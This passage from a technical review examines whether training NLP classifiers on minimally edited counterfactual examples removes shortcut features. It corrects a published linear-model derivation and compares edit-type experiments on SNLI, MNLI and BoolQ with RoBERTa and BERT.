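The mistake is in the last term. The average of (E + U)E is the average of E² plus the average of UE. Equation 18 of the published derivation sets the average of UE to zero, but edited and unedited features are related because both follow the label, even though their noise is independent. In positive examples, E averages m and U averages 1 − m. In negative examples both signs reverse, so the product averages m(1 − m) in either case. Without this term, the error comes out as 1/2 + m/(1 + m) − m, which exceeds 1/6 whenever 3m² − m − 1 is negative, and this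 condition gives the 0.77.

With the missing term restored, the average of (E + U)E is m + m² + m − m², or 2m, and the error becomes:

error = 1/2 − m/(1 + m) = (1 − m)/(2(1 + m))

The corrected error exceeds 1/6, the error with no edits, when 3(1 − m) is greater than 1 + m, or when m is below 0.5. At m = 0.6, the published formula gives an error of 0.275, which is above the 0.167 for no edits, while the corrected error is 0.125. The accuracies in the table support the correction, since incomplete edits with m = 0.5 give the same 76.0% as no edits when the shortcuts are uninformative.

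The main result, that unedited features get zero weight, still holds after the correction. But narrow edits turn out to be more useful than Joshi and He reported. Under these assumptions, edits that cover more than half of the label-relevant evidence help on data where the shortcuts no longer predict the label.

### Myopia

Fan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Unlock the Potential of Counterfactually-Augmented Data in Out-Of-Distribution Generalization*, reach the same pattern of weights using Fisher's linear discriminant, a classifier that finds the direction in which two classes lie furthest apart relative to the spread within each class. They model an edit as reversing the sign of a feature rather than shifting it. Their classifier gives weight to all features when trained on originals alone, but only to the edited features when trained on edited pairs. They call this neglect of unedited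 label-relevant features "myopia".

The measure of a classifier's quality here is the angle between its weights and those of an ideal classifier, which uses every label-relevant feature and no shortcuts. The cosine of this angle is 1 when the weights are proportional and falls as they diverge. In the worked example, the cosine is 1/√2 without edits and √m with incomplete edits. These values are equal at m = 0.5.

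The two criteria must rank the classifiers in the same way because, with the worked example's unit variances and uninformative shortcuts, accuracy is Φ of the cosine. The agreement also holds for shortcuts of other strengths. If the squared means of the shortcuts add up to s instead of 1, then accuracy, Fan and colleagues' cosine and the corrected version of Proposition 1 all put the break-even point at 1/(1 + s). To break even, edits must cover a quarter of the label-relevant features when the shortcuts carry three times as much evidence as those features, and three quarters when the shortcuts carry a third as much.

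Fan and colleagues use their criterion to explain why edits help more with sentiment than with inference. They argue that sentiment has fewer label-relevant features than inference, so an editor is likely to change most of them. The low agreement between editors of long film reviews makes this doubtful if each verdict in a review counts as a separate feature, but it is more plausible if the verdicts are variations on a few kinds of praise and blame. Film reviews might also have stronger shortcuts than inference data, which would lower their break-even point even if the editors' coverage were the same. Fan and colleagues do not estimate the break-even point or the editors' coverage for real text.

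They do offer examples of what a model might neglect. RoBERTa models trained on original and on edited reviews did about equally well on a test set of film-review sentences (86.4% and 85.5%), but the model trained on edits tended to fail on complicated sentence structures. One positive sentence begins "it's predictable, but it jumps through the expected hoops with style". The model trained on originals classified it as positive with a probability of 0.99, while the other classified it as negative with a probability of 0.52. Myopia would cause this kind of mistake, because editors mostly change words and leave structures such as "but" clauses in place. However, the researchers picked five such cases by hand, so the cases illustrate the idea more than they test it. Fan and colleagues build a training method on this account.

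Neural classifiers usually minimise cross-entropy rather than squared error. Cross-entropy penalises a low probability for the correct label. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *PairCFR* that classifiers trained this way still neglect the unedited features. They consider a classifier that passes a weighted sum of features through a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. The classifier must give the original and the revision opposite labels. Changing the weights on the revised features separates the two texts directly, while changing the weight on an unchanged feature raises or lowers both scores together.

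Their argument is informal, but it can be made exact in Joshi and He's model. For each pair, the gradient of the loss with respect to an unchanged feature's weight is the feature's value multiplied by (p₁ + p₂ − 1), where p₁ and p₂ are the predicted probabilities of a positive label for the two texts. When the classifier uses only edited features, these probabilities add up to 1 on average, because the edited features have mirror-image distributions under the two labels, so the average gradient is zero. Because the loss is convex, giving the unchanged features zero weight is optimal. The classifier's neglect of these features therefore comes from the balance of the data, not the choice of least squares.

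### How shortcuts survive the pairing

When every original has a revision, the linear model predicts that the fewer features editors change, the more features lose their weight. Shortcuts that editors leave unchanged are always among them. Narrow edits are often given as a reason why shortcuts survive, but under these conditions a surviving shortcut needs another explanation.

One is that researchers have revised only some of the originals. If they revise a fraction p of N examples, the training set contains N originals in which the shortcut goes with the label as usual and pN revisions in which it goes with the opposite label. The remaining correlation, as a share of the original one, is:

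(N − pN)/(N + pN) = (1 − p)/(1 + p)

Revising half of the originals leaves a third of the correlation between unedited shortcut features and the label, and revising 90% leaves about 5%. With 1,700 revisions among 19,000 originals, p is about 0.09, and 84% of the correlation remains. Naive Bayes trained on this mixture did no better than chance on revised reviews. Unedited features that are relevant to the label also keep 84% of their correlation, so adding ordinary examples makes the model underuse them less but also restores the shortcuts.

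Too many revisions can reverse a feature's correlation with a label. The inference data has four revisions per original, so a hypothesis word that remains in all of them appears once with the original label and twice with each of the other two. If the word was more common than average with one label among the originals, it becomes less common than average with that label in the full training set, by a fifth of the original excess. The same happens to an unedited feature that is relevant to the label, such as agreement in number. Agreement would become weak evidence against entailment, which is slightly worse than if the model ignored it.

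Gardner and colleagues derive a more general rule about how edits affect single words. They define edit sensitivity as the probability that an edit changes the label, given that a certain word appears in the edited text. If edits are independent of the words present, a word correlated with the label loses that correlation in the edited texts only when the sensitivity is one half, or when editors add or remove the word in every example, which is impractical. In the "horror" example, if edits always flip the label and leave the word alone, 70 negative and 30 positive reviews become 30 negative and 70 positive ones, which is equally unbalanced. If edits flip half of the labels in each group, the result is 50 of each.

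They checked this on edited BoolQ questions and IMDb reviews from a 2020 project. In the BoolQ questions, the median sensitivity was 0.429, and almost no word was detectably correlated with the answer after editing. In the reviews, the median was 1.00, and single words were about as strongly correlated with the label after editing as before.

This is consistent with the benefit of pairing. Minimal edits that always flip the label have a sensitivity of 1, but half of a fully paired training set is unedited originals, so only half the labels in the whole set have been flipped. The originals are essential to the method. A small recurrent network that Kaushik and colleagues trained only on revised reviews classified 89.1% of revised test reviews correctly but only 62.5% of originals. It had learned either the reverse of some of the old shortcuts or new ones that the editors had introduced.

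A shortcut can also survive if the edits themselves follow it, as when annotators write "not" to create contradictions. In the model, a shortcut that shifts by twice its mean on every edit keeps its full correlation, and one that shifts further becomes stronger than in the originals. Gardner and colleagues warn that their guarantee requires the edited words to be unrelated to the changes of label, and they doubt that human edits could ever meet this condition. They recommend monitoring single-word correlations during editing.

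Gardner and colleagues' goal that no single word should predict the label is stricter than the goal of counterfactual augmentation. If a dataset met it for every feature in Joshi and He's model, each feature's average product with the label would be zero, and least squares would give every feature zero weight. A linear classifier would then learn nothing, so the goal makes sense only for a classifier that can learn from combinations of words.

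### What the model leaves out

The linear model assumes that evidence adds up, which suits film reviews better than inference. A review can contain both praise and blame, and the balance decides its label. A hypothesis follows from a premise only if every detail agrees, and a single conflict is enough for a contradiction. An annotator who turns an entailment into a contradiction can therefore change just one detail, but one who turns a contradiction into an entailment has to repair every conflict. In one pair from Kaushik and colleagues, the premise describes a lady with a baby and four other children, and the hypothesis "The lady has three children" contradicts it. To create an entailment, the editor had to change the number, and wrote "many children". Edits from contradiction to entailment may cover features that edits in the other direction miss, and the linear model cannot represent this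 difference.

The clean division of features into label-relevant ones and shortcuts is also questionable. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) argues that the label depends on many of the features that researchers call spurious. The word "not" is a plausible example. Its presence alone is a poor reason to predict a contradiction, but removing it can change the correct label. A classifier that gave "not" zero weight would avoid the shortcut but would also misread sentences where the word affects the label.

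Correlated noise between features can lower the classifier's accuracy. Suppose two features are equally strong predictors of the label, editors change only one of them, and their noise has a correlation of 0.5. Least squares then gives the unedited feature a negative weight, one third the size of the other's. The unedited feature no longer predicts the label in the training data, but its noise is correlated with the edited feature's noise, so subtracting it cancels some of that noise. On new data, the unedited feature predicts the label again, so subtracting it lowers accuracy from 76.0% to about 70%. Fan and colleagues list both the neglect of interactions between features and an idealised view of editing as limitations of their analysis.

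Pretraining could reduce the neglect of unedited features. The linear model learns a separate weight for each feature from scratch, but BERT and RoBERTa have already learned from a large body of text which words are used in similar ways. If such a model represents a conflicting verb and a conflicting number similarly, training on edited verbs should also improve how it handles numbers. It would then neglect unedited features only partly, and how much would depend on how closely they resemble the edited ones.

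## Experiments that vary the type and number of edits

The linear model predicts that a network trained only on pairs that differ by inserted words will become good at judging insertions but somewhat worse at handling numbers, verbs and negation. Joshi and He tested this by training RoBERTa on sets that each contained one type of edit.

### Training on a single edit type

For the inference task, the researchers chose the three edit types with enough examples to train on: word replacements (lexical), insertions, and phrase replacements (resemantic). Each training set held 700 originals and 700 revisions of a single type, and the baseline trained on 1,400 ordinary SNLI pairs. Each of the six edit types had its own test set, also made up of originals and their revisions. They trained every model five times from different random seeds and averaged the accuracies. In the table, each row is a training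 set and each column is a test set.

| Training data | Lexical | Insert | Resemantic | Quantifier | Negation | Delete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 75.2 | 74.9 | 76.8 | 74.4 | 69.3 | 65.8 |
| Lexical edits | 79.7 | 68.6 | 71.5 | 69.9 | 66.0 | 61.8 |
| Insertions | 67.8 | 79.3 | 70.5 | 66.3 | 55.0 | 69.8 |
| Resemantic edits | 77.1 | 76.4 | 75.3 | 71.3 | 66.8 | 70.2 |

Training on insertions had the most uneven effect. It raised accuracy on insertions from 74.9% to 79.3% but lowered accuracy on negation from 69.3% to 55.0%. Accuracy on numbers, word replacements and phrase replacements fell by 6 to 8 points each. Training on word replacements raised accuracy on word replacements and lowered it by 3 to 6 points on every other type of edit.

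The insertion-trained model beat the baseline on deletions, but these were hardly new to it, since a deletion is an insertion in reverse. "The man is digging" and "The tall man is digging" form the same training pair whichever sentence the editor started from. The model did worse than the baseline on all four edit types that were new to it.

The model trained on phrase replacements was the exception. It beat the baseline on word replacements, insertions and deletions, and lost only 2 to 3 points on numbers and negation. Joshi and He attribute this to the breadth of the category, since replacing a phrase can change almost anything in a sentence. That fits the idea of coverage, because a single broad edit type can change many features. Breadth doesn't explain why the model scored slightly below the baseline on phrase replacements themselves (75.3% against 76.8%), but a gap this small on 640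 test examples could easily be chance.

### The same test on yes/no questions

On BoolQ, however, Joshi and He found that a model trained only on edited questions did no better than guessing, so they swapped 683 examples of one edit type into the full set of 9,427 training questions.

| Training data | Lexical | Negation | Resemantic | Quantifier | Insert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | 65.8 | 62.6 | 69.0 | 61.0 | 57.1 |
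| With lexical edits | 77.4 | 64.3 | 80.8 | 70.8 | 66.8 |
| With negation edits | 63.2 | 72.9 | 66.7 | 61.8 | 65.4 |
| With resemantic edits | 72.3 | 64.9 | 75.6 | 70.0 | 64.9 |

Training on edits beat the baseline in ten of the twelve combinations where the training and test types differed, and in seven of those by more than 6 points. The only losses came from training on negation edits, which scored 2.6 points below the baseline on word replacements and 2.2 below it on phrase replacements. Training on word replacements scored higher on phrase replacements than training on phrase replacements did (80.8% against 75.6%).

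This is weak evidence against neglect, because the design could hardly have shown any. At most 683 of the 9,427 training questions were revisions. In the linear model, a feature that no revision changed would keep at least (9,427 − 2 × 683)/9,427, or about 85%, of its correlation with the answer. The inference experiment, by contrast, paired every original with a revision, which leaves an unedited feature with no correlation with the answer.

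The BoolQ baseline was also at an unusual disadvantage, because the workers had written their edits to be hard for a very similar model. Khashabi and colleagues report that RoBERTa, trained on ordinary BoolQ questions, answered 86.1% of ordinary questions correctly but only 68.7% of the edited ones. Training on almost any of these edited questions might therefore improve accuracy on the rest, whatever feature the editor changed.

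The inference baseline has a milder form of this handicap. Its shortcuts are of little use on test sets where half the examples are revisions, so edited training data should have an advantage there. The losses on unseen edit types are therefore more informative, if they are real.

### Reruns and a larger training set

The baseline in the main inference table used a single sample of SNLI. The five training runs vary the random seed but not the data, so the averages don't show whether that sample was typical. In an appendix, Joshi and He averaged the baseline over five different samples. Its accuracy fell on all six tests, including from 74.4% to 69.1% on numbers, so the original sample had apparently produced unusually high scores.

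Another check in the appendix used 7,000 training examples, of which 10% were revisions of one type. The table below gives the difference from the baseline, in points, for all three arrangements.

| Training data and comparison | Lexical | Insert | Resemantic | Quantifier | Negation | Delete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical, main table | +4.5 | −6.3 | −5.3 | −4.5 | −3.3 | −4.0 |
| Lexical, resampled baseline | +6.8 | +2.7 | +1.1 | +3.3 | +2.0 | +3.4 |
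| Lexical, 7,000 examples | +3.6 | −0.8 | +1.0 | −0.2 | +0.8 | −0.2 |
| Insertions, main table | −7.3 | +4.4 | −6.2 | −8.1 | −14.3 | +4.0 |
| Insertions, resampled baseline | −4.0 | +7.6 | −2.1 | −1.0 | −9.0 | +5.2 |
| Insertions, 7,000 examples | +0.5 | +0.9 | +0.7 | +1.0 | 0.0 | +0.6 |
| Resemantic, main table | +2.0 | +1.5 | −1.5 | −3.1 | −2.5 | +4.4 |
| Resemantic, resampled baseline | +2.2 | +5.2 | +1.6 | +1.7 | +0.5 | +6.8 |
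| Resemantic, 7,000 examples | +1.3 | −0.1 | +1.2 | +0.7 | −1.5 | +3.0 |

Compared with the resampled baseline, word replacements help with all five other types instead of harming them. Phrase replacements also beat this baseline on every test. Only insertions still do harm, on the same four types as before.

The changed baseline only partly explains the reversal. The appendix also gives higher scores for the model trained on word replacements, such as 74.0% on insertions, compared with 68.6% in the main table. This is probably because RoBERTa's results are unstable when it trains on only 1,400 examples. The five runs behind the 68.6% had a standard deviation of 5.3 points. Different training data can't explain much of the increase, because the dataset contains about 784 pairs with a word replacement, so any two selections of 700 must share at least 616.

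Joshi and He conclude that most of their trends hold up in this check. The specialisation trend does, because in all three arrangements each kind of edit is still the best of the three at preparing a model for its own test. But the claim that training on one type of edit leaves a model worse off than training on no edits now depends on insertions.

The largest insertion effect is also the hardest to measure, because the negation test has only 80 examples and each one changes accuracy by 1.25 points. The standard error of an accuracy p measured on n examples is √(p(1 − p)/n), which is 5.2 points for the baseline's 69.3% and 5.6 points for the other model's 55.0%. If the two models made their mistakes independently, the standard error of their difference would be √(5.2² + 5.6²), or 7.6 points. The gap of 14.3 points in the main table is 1.9 times that, and the gap of 9.0 points after resampling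 is only 1.2 times.

This calculation is rough. Two models usually fail on many of the same examples, which makes a difference between them more reliable than the formula implies. But the 80 examples are 40 pairs, and the two examples in each pair share most of their text, so they carry less information than 80 unrelated examples. Averaging over five runs doesn't remove this problem, because every run uses the same 80 examples.

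Training with insertions did worse than the resampled baseline on four edit types, which together have 1,332 test examples. Across these examples, the average shortfall was 2.9 points, with a standard error of about 1.7 on the same assumption. Harm is therefore more likely than not, but it is not established, and any harm looks much smaller than the drop from 69.3% to 55.0% suggests. The evidence is stronger for the best-supported gain on BoolQ, where training with word replacements raised accuracy on phrase replacements by 11.8 points on 332 questions, about 3.5 standard errors.

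With 7,000 examples, most of the harm disappears. Insertions no longer reduce performance on any test, and the largest loss is 1.5 points on negation, little more than one test example. Joshi and He suggest that the many ordinary pairs keep the model from overfitting to one type of edit. The linear model predicts a similar result. With 6,300 originals and 700 revisions, unedited features and shortcuts both keep 80% of their correlation with the label, so a mixture that prevents the model from neglecting unedited features also preserves most of the shortcut correlations that the edits were meant to remove.

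### Other differences between the training sets

The edited sets contained at most 700 distinct originals, half the baseline's 1,400, so they had fewer premises and less varied wording. This could account for part of any loss against the baseline, but it can't explain the differences between edit types, because all three edited sets had the same limit. In the appendix table, models trained on word replacements and phrase replacements scored 68.8% and 67.3% on negation, while the one trained on insertions scored 57.8%. Insertions in particular seem to prepare a model poorly for negation.

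One possible explanation for the gap is that insertions and negations change labels differently. Adding a word to a hypothesis usually adds a claim that the premise doesn't settle. For example, a photo caption that mentions a man digging entails "The man is digging" but leaves open whether "The tall man is digging" is true. Many insertions into hypotheses should therefore turn entailment into neutral, whereas negation typically separates entailment from contradiction. Training data made from insertions might include few pairs that contrast entailment with contradiction, which the negation test requires. A model trained on this data would then fail the test because it had too few examples of contradiction, even if it gave negation words their proper weight. Insertions into premises are less predictable, since an added detail can settle a question or create a conflict. Counting the label changes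 for each edit type would show how much of the gap comes from this difference.

Model selection also favoured specialisation. From each training run, Joshi and He kept the version that did best on held-out examples of the type it had trained on. In a run trained on insertions, a version that was slightly worse on insertions but much better on everything else would have been discarded.

Neglect and uneven labels would both lower accuracy on the same test, so their effects can't be separated using the table alone. A cleaner experiment would balance the label changes across edit types, use the same originals for each type, and use a mixed set of examples to choose which version of the model to keep. Kaushik and colleagues' data are a useful starting point because every original has four revisions, but editors seldom used two different edit types to make the same label change to the same sentence.

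### Adding edit types at a fixed size

Real collections of edits mix many types, and the linear model predicts that a mixture will work better than a single type because it changes more features. Joshi and He tested this on MNLI. They started with a training set of 700 originals and 700 insertions, then added one edit type at a time until all six were present, keeping the total at 1,400 examples.

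Accuracy on MNLI rose as the number of edit types grew. With all six types, the edited data gave better results than 1,400 ordinary SNLI pairs. The amount of data stayed the same, so the improvement must come from the content of the edits. This is also the paper's most direct evidence that variety helps on text from a different source. MNLI's validation set has about 20,000 pairs, so sampling error hardly matters.

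The order in which edit types were added weakens the result. The series starts with insertions, and in the earlier experiment models trained on insertions did worst on other types. Each new type replaced some insertions, so accuracy could have risen simply because insertions made up less of the data. Word replacements or phrase replacements alone might have done as well as the full mixture. Ruling this out would require several series starting with different types, or a comparison of the mixture with the best single type.

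The scarce types can't have contributed many examples either, since the dataset contains only about 100 negation edits and 172 edits to number words. If these small groups did improve accuracy on MNLI, then a few dozen examples of a missing type help more than the same number of a common one. People collecting edits could then improve accuracy with a modest effort to fill the gaps.

### Edited and ordinary data in equal amounts

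The mixture beat ordinary data at 1,400 examples, but Huang and colleagues had found no such advantage at 8,300. To reconcile the two results, Joshi and He trained models on increasing amounts of edited data and on matching amounts of ordinary SNLI pairs. On MNLI, the models trained on edited data did better only below about 2,000 examples. Beyond that, the benefit of adding edited data levelled off while adding ordinary pairs continued to help, so the models trained on ordinary pairs did better.

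Huang and colleagues took more care than most with the comparison at 8,300 examples. They drew five separate sets of ordinary pairs and compared median scores, each from 20 training runs with randomly chosen learning rates, batch sizes and seeds. They also trained RoBERTa on only the roughly 1,700 unedited originals. It did worse on MNLI than the model that also saw the revisions, so adding edits to a fixed set of originals helped. But adding a similar number of new ordinary pairs would have helped at least as much, so the edits save no money if workers take as long over an edit as over a new pair.

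Stronger pretraining seems to reduce the value of edits. Joshi and He trained both BERT and RoBERTa on edited data and on ordinary SNLI pairs, and tested them on MNLI. BERT scored 60.2% with edits and 59.7% without, a difference smaller than the standard deviation of about one point across the runs with edits. RoBERTa scored 70.0% with edits and 73.8% without. That gap of 3.7 points (before rounding) is about five times the standard error expected from variation between training runs.

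They had expected a pattern like this because of earlier evidence that better pretrained models learn more from rare examples. If RoBERTa can learn from a handful of ordinary pairs that numbers matter, it benefits less from edits that show this, and edited data that make numbers look irrelevant can do it more harm. Two models are weak evidence for a trend, however. BERT and RoBERTa also differ in how they were trained and on how much text, and neither is much of a guide to the far larger models of 2026.

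Fan and colleagues report the opposite result on the same task. Edited data generally beat the same amount of ordinary data in their comparison, except with a small recurrent network on inference. That exception is weak evidence, because the network scored 34.7% on MNLI after training on edited pairs, about what guessing among three labels would achieve. An earlier conference paper by the same team, *Improving the Out-Of-Distribution Generalization Capability of Language Models* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2023), makes only the weaker claim that edited data cannot always outperform the same amount of ordinary data.

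The disagreement probably comes from the baselines. Fan and colleagues' RoBERTa scored 71.0% on MNLI after training on the edited data, close to Joshi and He's 70.0%. For the edited data to score higher than ordinary data, Fan and colleagues' baseline must have been well below Joshi and He's 73.8%. The choice of sample could explain some of that gap, since the baseline varied a lot between samples in the experiment on single edit types. Fan and colleagues also trained differently, using batches of only five examples and keeping the version of the model that performed best on the training set, which favours memorisation. Huang and colleagues' result is the most trustworthy of the three because they used five samples and searched over settings. They found neither a gain nor a loss.

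### The cost and number of edited questions

The evidence on yes/no questions conflicts too. Khashabi and colleagues trained the large version of RoBERTa on a fixed total of 3,700 questions while varying how many came from the same original. The training sets ranged from 3,700 independent questions to 951 originals with up to three edited versions each. On two of the three tests, accuracy was about the same across these sets, so an edited question improved accuracy roughly as much as a new one.

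When they instead fixed the number of originals at 1,000 and added edited versions, accuracy rose with each addition, even when it was a second or third edit of the same question. This is consistent with each further edit changing a feature that the earlier ones had missed, but the gain may also come from the extra data, since the training set grew from 1,000 to 4,000 questions.

The main argument for edited questions is therefore that they cost less. Khashabi and colleagues paid $0.20 for an edited question and estimated $0.60 for a new one. At those prices, an original with three edits costs as much as two new questions, so a budget for 1,500 new questions buys about 3,000 questions in groups of four. On that budget, the edited data raised accuracy by about 10 points on expert-written edits of BoolQ questions and by about 5 on MultiRC, a set of reading-comprehension questions from other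 sources. Khashabi and colleagues put the break-even price of an edited question at around 60% of the cost of a new one.

Joshi and He's learning curve for MultiRC looks much worse. They report F1, a score that balances missed and false positives, because the test has more answers of one kind than the other. With about 1,000 training examples, models trained on edited questions did as well as those trained on ordinary ones. As the amount of edited data grew, the score fell. They suspect that training fitted the models too closely to the few kinds of edit in BoolQ.

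Khashabi and colleagues report the opposite result in their appendix. After training on their full edited set of 9,727 questions, RoBERTa classified 76.5% of the MultiRC questions correctly, against 70.3% after training on a similar number of ordinary BoolQ questions. Their larger model may partly explain the difference, since it learned well from edited questions alone, whereas Joshi and He's model did no better than guessing in their first attempts. The MultiRC test has only 260 questions, so the 6-point gap is about 1.6 standard errors. Neither this gain nor the decline that Joshi and He found is well established.

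### Reading the plateau

Joshi and He interpret the levelling-off on MNLI as a sign of low coverage. Each new batch of ordinary pairs brings examples in which other features decide the label, but editors may keep making the same few changes. On this view, the edited data stop helping once the model has learned the features that editors tend to change.

The plateau would also appear if the edits covered every feature but the texts were too repetitive. The edited set has less varied wording than the ordinary one, and a model might stop improving because it is trained on the same captions again and again. Khashabi and colleagues' experiment with 3,700 questions is some evidence against this, because cutting the number of originals by three quarters made little difference on two of the tests. But their experiment used search questions instead of photo captions, and their model was larger.

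Shortcuts that carry over to the test set are another possible explanation. Crowd workers wrote the hypotheses in SNLI and MNLI under similar instructions, and negation words are a sign of contradiction in both. A model trained on ordinary SNLI pairs can learn shortcuts that also work on MNLI, and it will learn them better as its training set grows. In the linear model's worked example, if shortcuts keep 30% of their strength in the test data, edits help only when they cover more than about 85% of the label-relevant evidence. Edited data covering 80% of the evidence would then do worse than ordinary data on MNLI, and the cause would be the shortcuts that carry over rather than low coverage.

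The early advantage of edited data can also be explained without a theory of coverage. When a model has few examples, a pair that differs by one word shows which word affects the label, while an unpaired sentence leaves many candidates. As ordinary examples accumulate, they also narrow down the candidates, so pairing helps less. The curves could therefore converge even if the edits were complete.

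Low coverage explains why the mixture of six edit types beat ordinary data at a size where insertions alone did not, a result that fits the other explanations less naturally. It is therefore a reasonable explanation of the curves, but the curves add little evidence for it. An experiment to separate the explanations would add edits of new features to the same originals and check whether the plateau moves, ideally on a test set where the usual shortcuts don't help.

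### Newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated the edit-type test on a model from 2025 or 2026. The closest design is in *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks* (2026), which compares 14 fine-tuned versions of each of several code-writing models, some trained on one type of altered input and others on mixtures. But the alterations are noise that leaves the correct answer unchanged, so they can't make one label-relevant feature look more useful than another.

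*Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* (2026) tested counterfactual training data written by language models. Training on this data generally improved accuracy on human-written counterfactuals for topic classification in several languages. On natural language inference, it lowered accuracy in English, but accuracy in Arabic, Hindi and Swahili improved when the training data included counterfactuals in several languages. The poor result for English inference matches the findings from 2020 and 2021, when people wrote the edits.

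*Macro* (2026) tested augmentation with Gemma 3, a 12-billion-parameter model from Google, on two multilingual classification tasks. Fine-tuning on the original data already brought most of the available improvement. Counterfactuals from the paper's own method added a little on both tasks, while those from a simpler method lowered accuracy by 0.8% and 2.2%. These results are at least consistent with strong models gaining less from edits, but the experiment mixes all kinds of edit. It is still unknown whether a current model trained only on insertions would get worse at judging numbers or negation.

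## Shortcuts that remain or grow in models trained on edited data

Neglected features explain only some of the mistakes of models trained on edited data. Edits remove some shortcuts but leave others in place and strengthen a few.

### Shortcuts that edits remove

Edits best reduce a model's reliance on words that editors never change, such as "horror" and "romantic" in the film reviews. Kaushik and colleagues found that these words had large weights in linear models trained only on originals or only on revisions, but lost their influence in models trained on both.

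The inference data can be used to test a model's behaviour as well as its weights. An editor who rewrites the premise leaves the hypothesis unchanged, so any cue in the hypothesis still points to the old label, which is now wrong. The table shows accuracy on the original pairs and on the two kinds of revised pair. Always choosing the most common label would score about 35% on each.

| Model and training data | Original pairs | Revised premise | Revised hypothesis |
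|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis only, 8,300 ordinary pairs | 60.2 | 20.5 | 46.6 |
| Hypothesis only, 8,300 original and revised pairs | 44.0 | 25.8 | 43.2 |
| BERT, 8,300 ordinary pairs | 77.8 | 44.6 | 66.1 |
| BERT, 8,300 original and revised pairs | 73.5 | 64.6 | 69.6 |
| BERT, 500,000 ordinary pairs | 90.4 | 54.3 | 74.3 |

BERT receives both the premise and the hypothesis, but after training on 8,300 ordinary pairs it scored 33 points lower on revised premises than on original pairs. Training on a mix of original and revised pairs of the same total size raised its accuracy on revised premises from 44.6% to 64.6%, while sixty times as much ordinary data raised it only to 54.3%. Some of the gain from edits may come from familiarity with the way editors write. But that familiarity should also help with revised hypotheses, where accuracy rose only 3.5 points, so BERT probably learned to rely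 less on cues in the hypothesis.

### A few revisions among many originals

This protection weakens when most of the originals have no revision. Kaushik and colleagues added their 1,700 revised film reviews to 19,000 originals and compared this larger set with a balanced set of 1,700 originals and the same revisions. The table shows accuracy on revised test reviews.

| Model | 19,000 originals | 19,000 originals and 1,700 revisions | 1,700 originals and 1,700 revisions |
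|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 42.8 | 48.4 | 91.2 |
| SVM | 60.9 | 76.2 | 87.3 |
| Small recurrent network | 68.0 | 79.5 | 92.0 |
| ELMo-based model | 64.3 | 84.6 | 92.0 |
| BERT | 88.3 | 93.9 | 95.1 |

Every model did worse on revised reviews when its training data included the extra originals. In the linear model, an unedited shortcut keeps about 84% of its correlation with the label in this mixture. Naive Bayes stays close to this calculation because it sets each word's weight from counts of that word alone. An SVM fits all its weights together, and the examples that are hard to classify affect them most, which may be why the few revisions influenced it more.

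BERT lost only 1.2 points of accuracy, or about six of the 488 test reviews, which could be chance. Its accuracy on revised reviews also rose with more unedited training data, from 86.1% with 3,400 reviews to 88.3% with 19,000. Naive Bayes fell from 48.2% to 42.8% with the same increase. The extra reviews apparently taught BERT more about sentiment but mainly strengthened the shortcuts in Naive Bayes.

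The extra originals also helped on original test reviews, where BERT scored 93.2% with the large mixture and 88.5% with the balanced set. Naive Bayes was the only model that did worse with the mixture, and the difference was small. Someone who expects ordinary film reviews might reasonably prefer the mixture.

Tests on revised reviews also favour models trained on revisions, because editing leaves traces. Kaushik and colleagues trained BERT to tell revised reviews from originals, and it was right 77.3% of the time. A sentiment model could in principle recognise an edited review and treat its genre words as signs of the opposite sentiment, which wouldn't help on ordinary text. The better results on Amazon and Yelp reviews suggest that this doesn't fully explain the models' performance. In the inference data, BERT spotted revisions about as accurately as a model that always guessed "revised",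 so the problem is probably smaller there.

Matton and colleagues address surviving shortcuts without revising the training data. A helper model changes the suspected shortcut in a test example, and the method takes a weighted average of the main model's predictions on the altered versions. Its accuracy approached that of models fine-tuned on data in which the shortcut was balanced. However, the method requires someone to identify the shortcut first, which minimal editing was meant to make unnecessary.

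### How an edit can create a shortcut

The balancing argument works for "horror" because editors leave the word unchanged, but it fails for a word that editors add whenever they want a particular label.

Suppose a dataset has 100 entailments and 100 contradictions, and "not" appears in the hypotheses of 5 entailments and 10 contradictions. A hypothesis with "not" is then a contradiction 67% of the time. Editors now revise all 200 examples to flip their labels. They delete "not" from the 15 hypotheses that contain it, and they turn 20 of the other entailments into contradictions by inserting it. In the original and edited data combined, "not" appears in 30 contradictions and still only 5 entailments, so a hypothesis with "not" is a contradiction 86% of the time. The word is also more common than before, which gives a model more reason to learn the pattern.

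Real editors seem to behave somewhat like this. They often inserted "no" to turn a hypothesis into a contradiction, but "no" is not among the ten words they removed most often when they rewrote a contradiction as something else.

Joshi and He found that most hypotheses containing "no", "not" or "n't" were already contradictions among the SNLI originals, and that the share was larger in the edited data. Relatively few edits may be enough to cause such a shift, because negation is rare in SNLI. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* lists the two-word phrases most typical of contradictions in the corpus. The five that contain a negation, such as "nobody is" and "no one", occur at most 3,925 times in about 550,000 pairs. "Nobody is" occurs 1,784 times, always in a contradiction.

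Collecting more edits of the same kind would not solve the problem. Gardner and colleagues model human bias as the rejection of some examples. Suppose a word would naturally appear equally often with labels A and B, but writers discard a fraction r of the examples that pair it with A and try again. The word then appears with B in 1/(2 − r) of the examples that contain it. That share is 67% when r is 0.5 and 91% when r is 0.9, however many examples they write.

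Models learn from mild biases too. Gardner and colleagues gave single words to a version of ALBERT, a relative of BERT, that had been fine-tuned on SNLI. For the 50 words with the strongest statistical link to contradiction, the predicted probability of contradiction was on average 12.5 percentage points higher than for the 50 with the weakest link. The difference was 14.7 points for entailment and 7.9 for neutral. The researchers acknowledge that one-word inputs are unnatural, so the effect in full sentences may differ.

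### Old cues in new hypotheses

Negation is only one of the cues that editors brought back. The hypothesis-only network trained on edited data still scored 44.0% on original pairs, about nine points above the baseline. Each original hypothesis appears in the training set once with each of the three labels, so it gives the network no information about the label. The advantage must therefore come from cues in the revised hypotheses, each of which appears with only one label.

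Kaushik and colleagues instead attribute the advantage mainly to the original pairs, because the network scored only 32.4% when trained on revisions alone. But without the originals, each original hypothesis appears only with the two labels it did not originally have, so its cues point away from its original label. Adding the originals cancels this reversal and lets the network benefit from the cues in the revised hypotheses.

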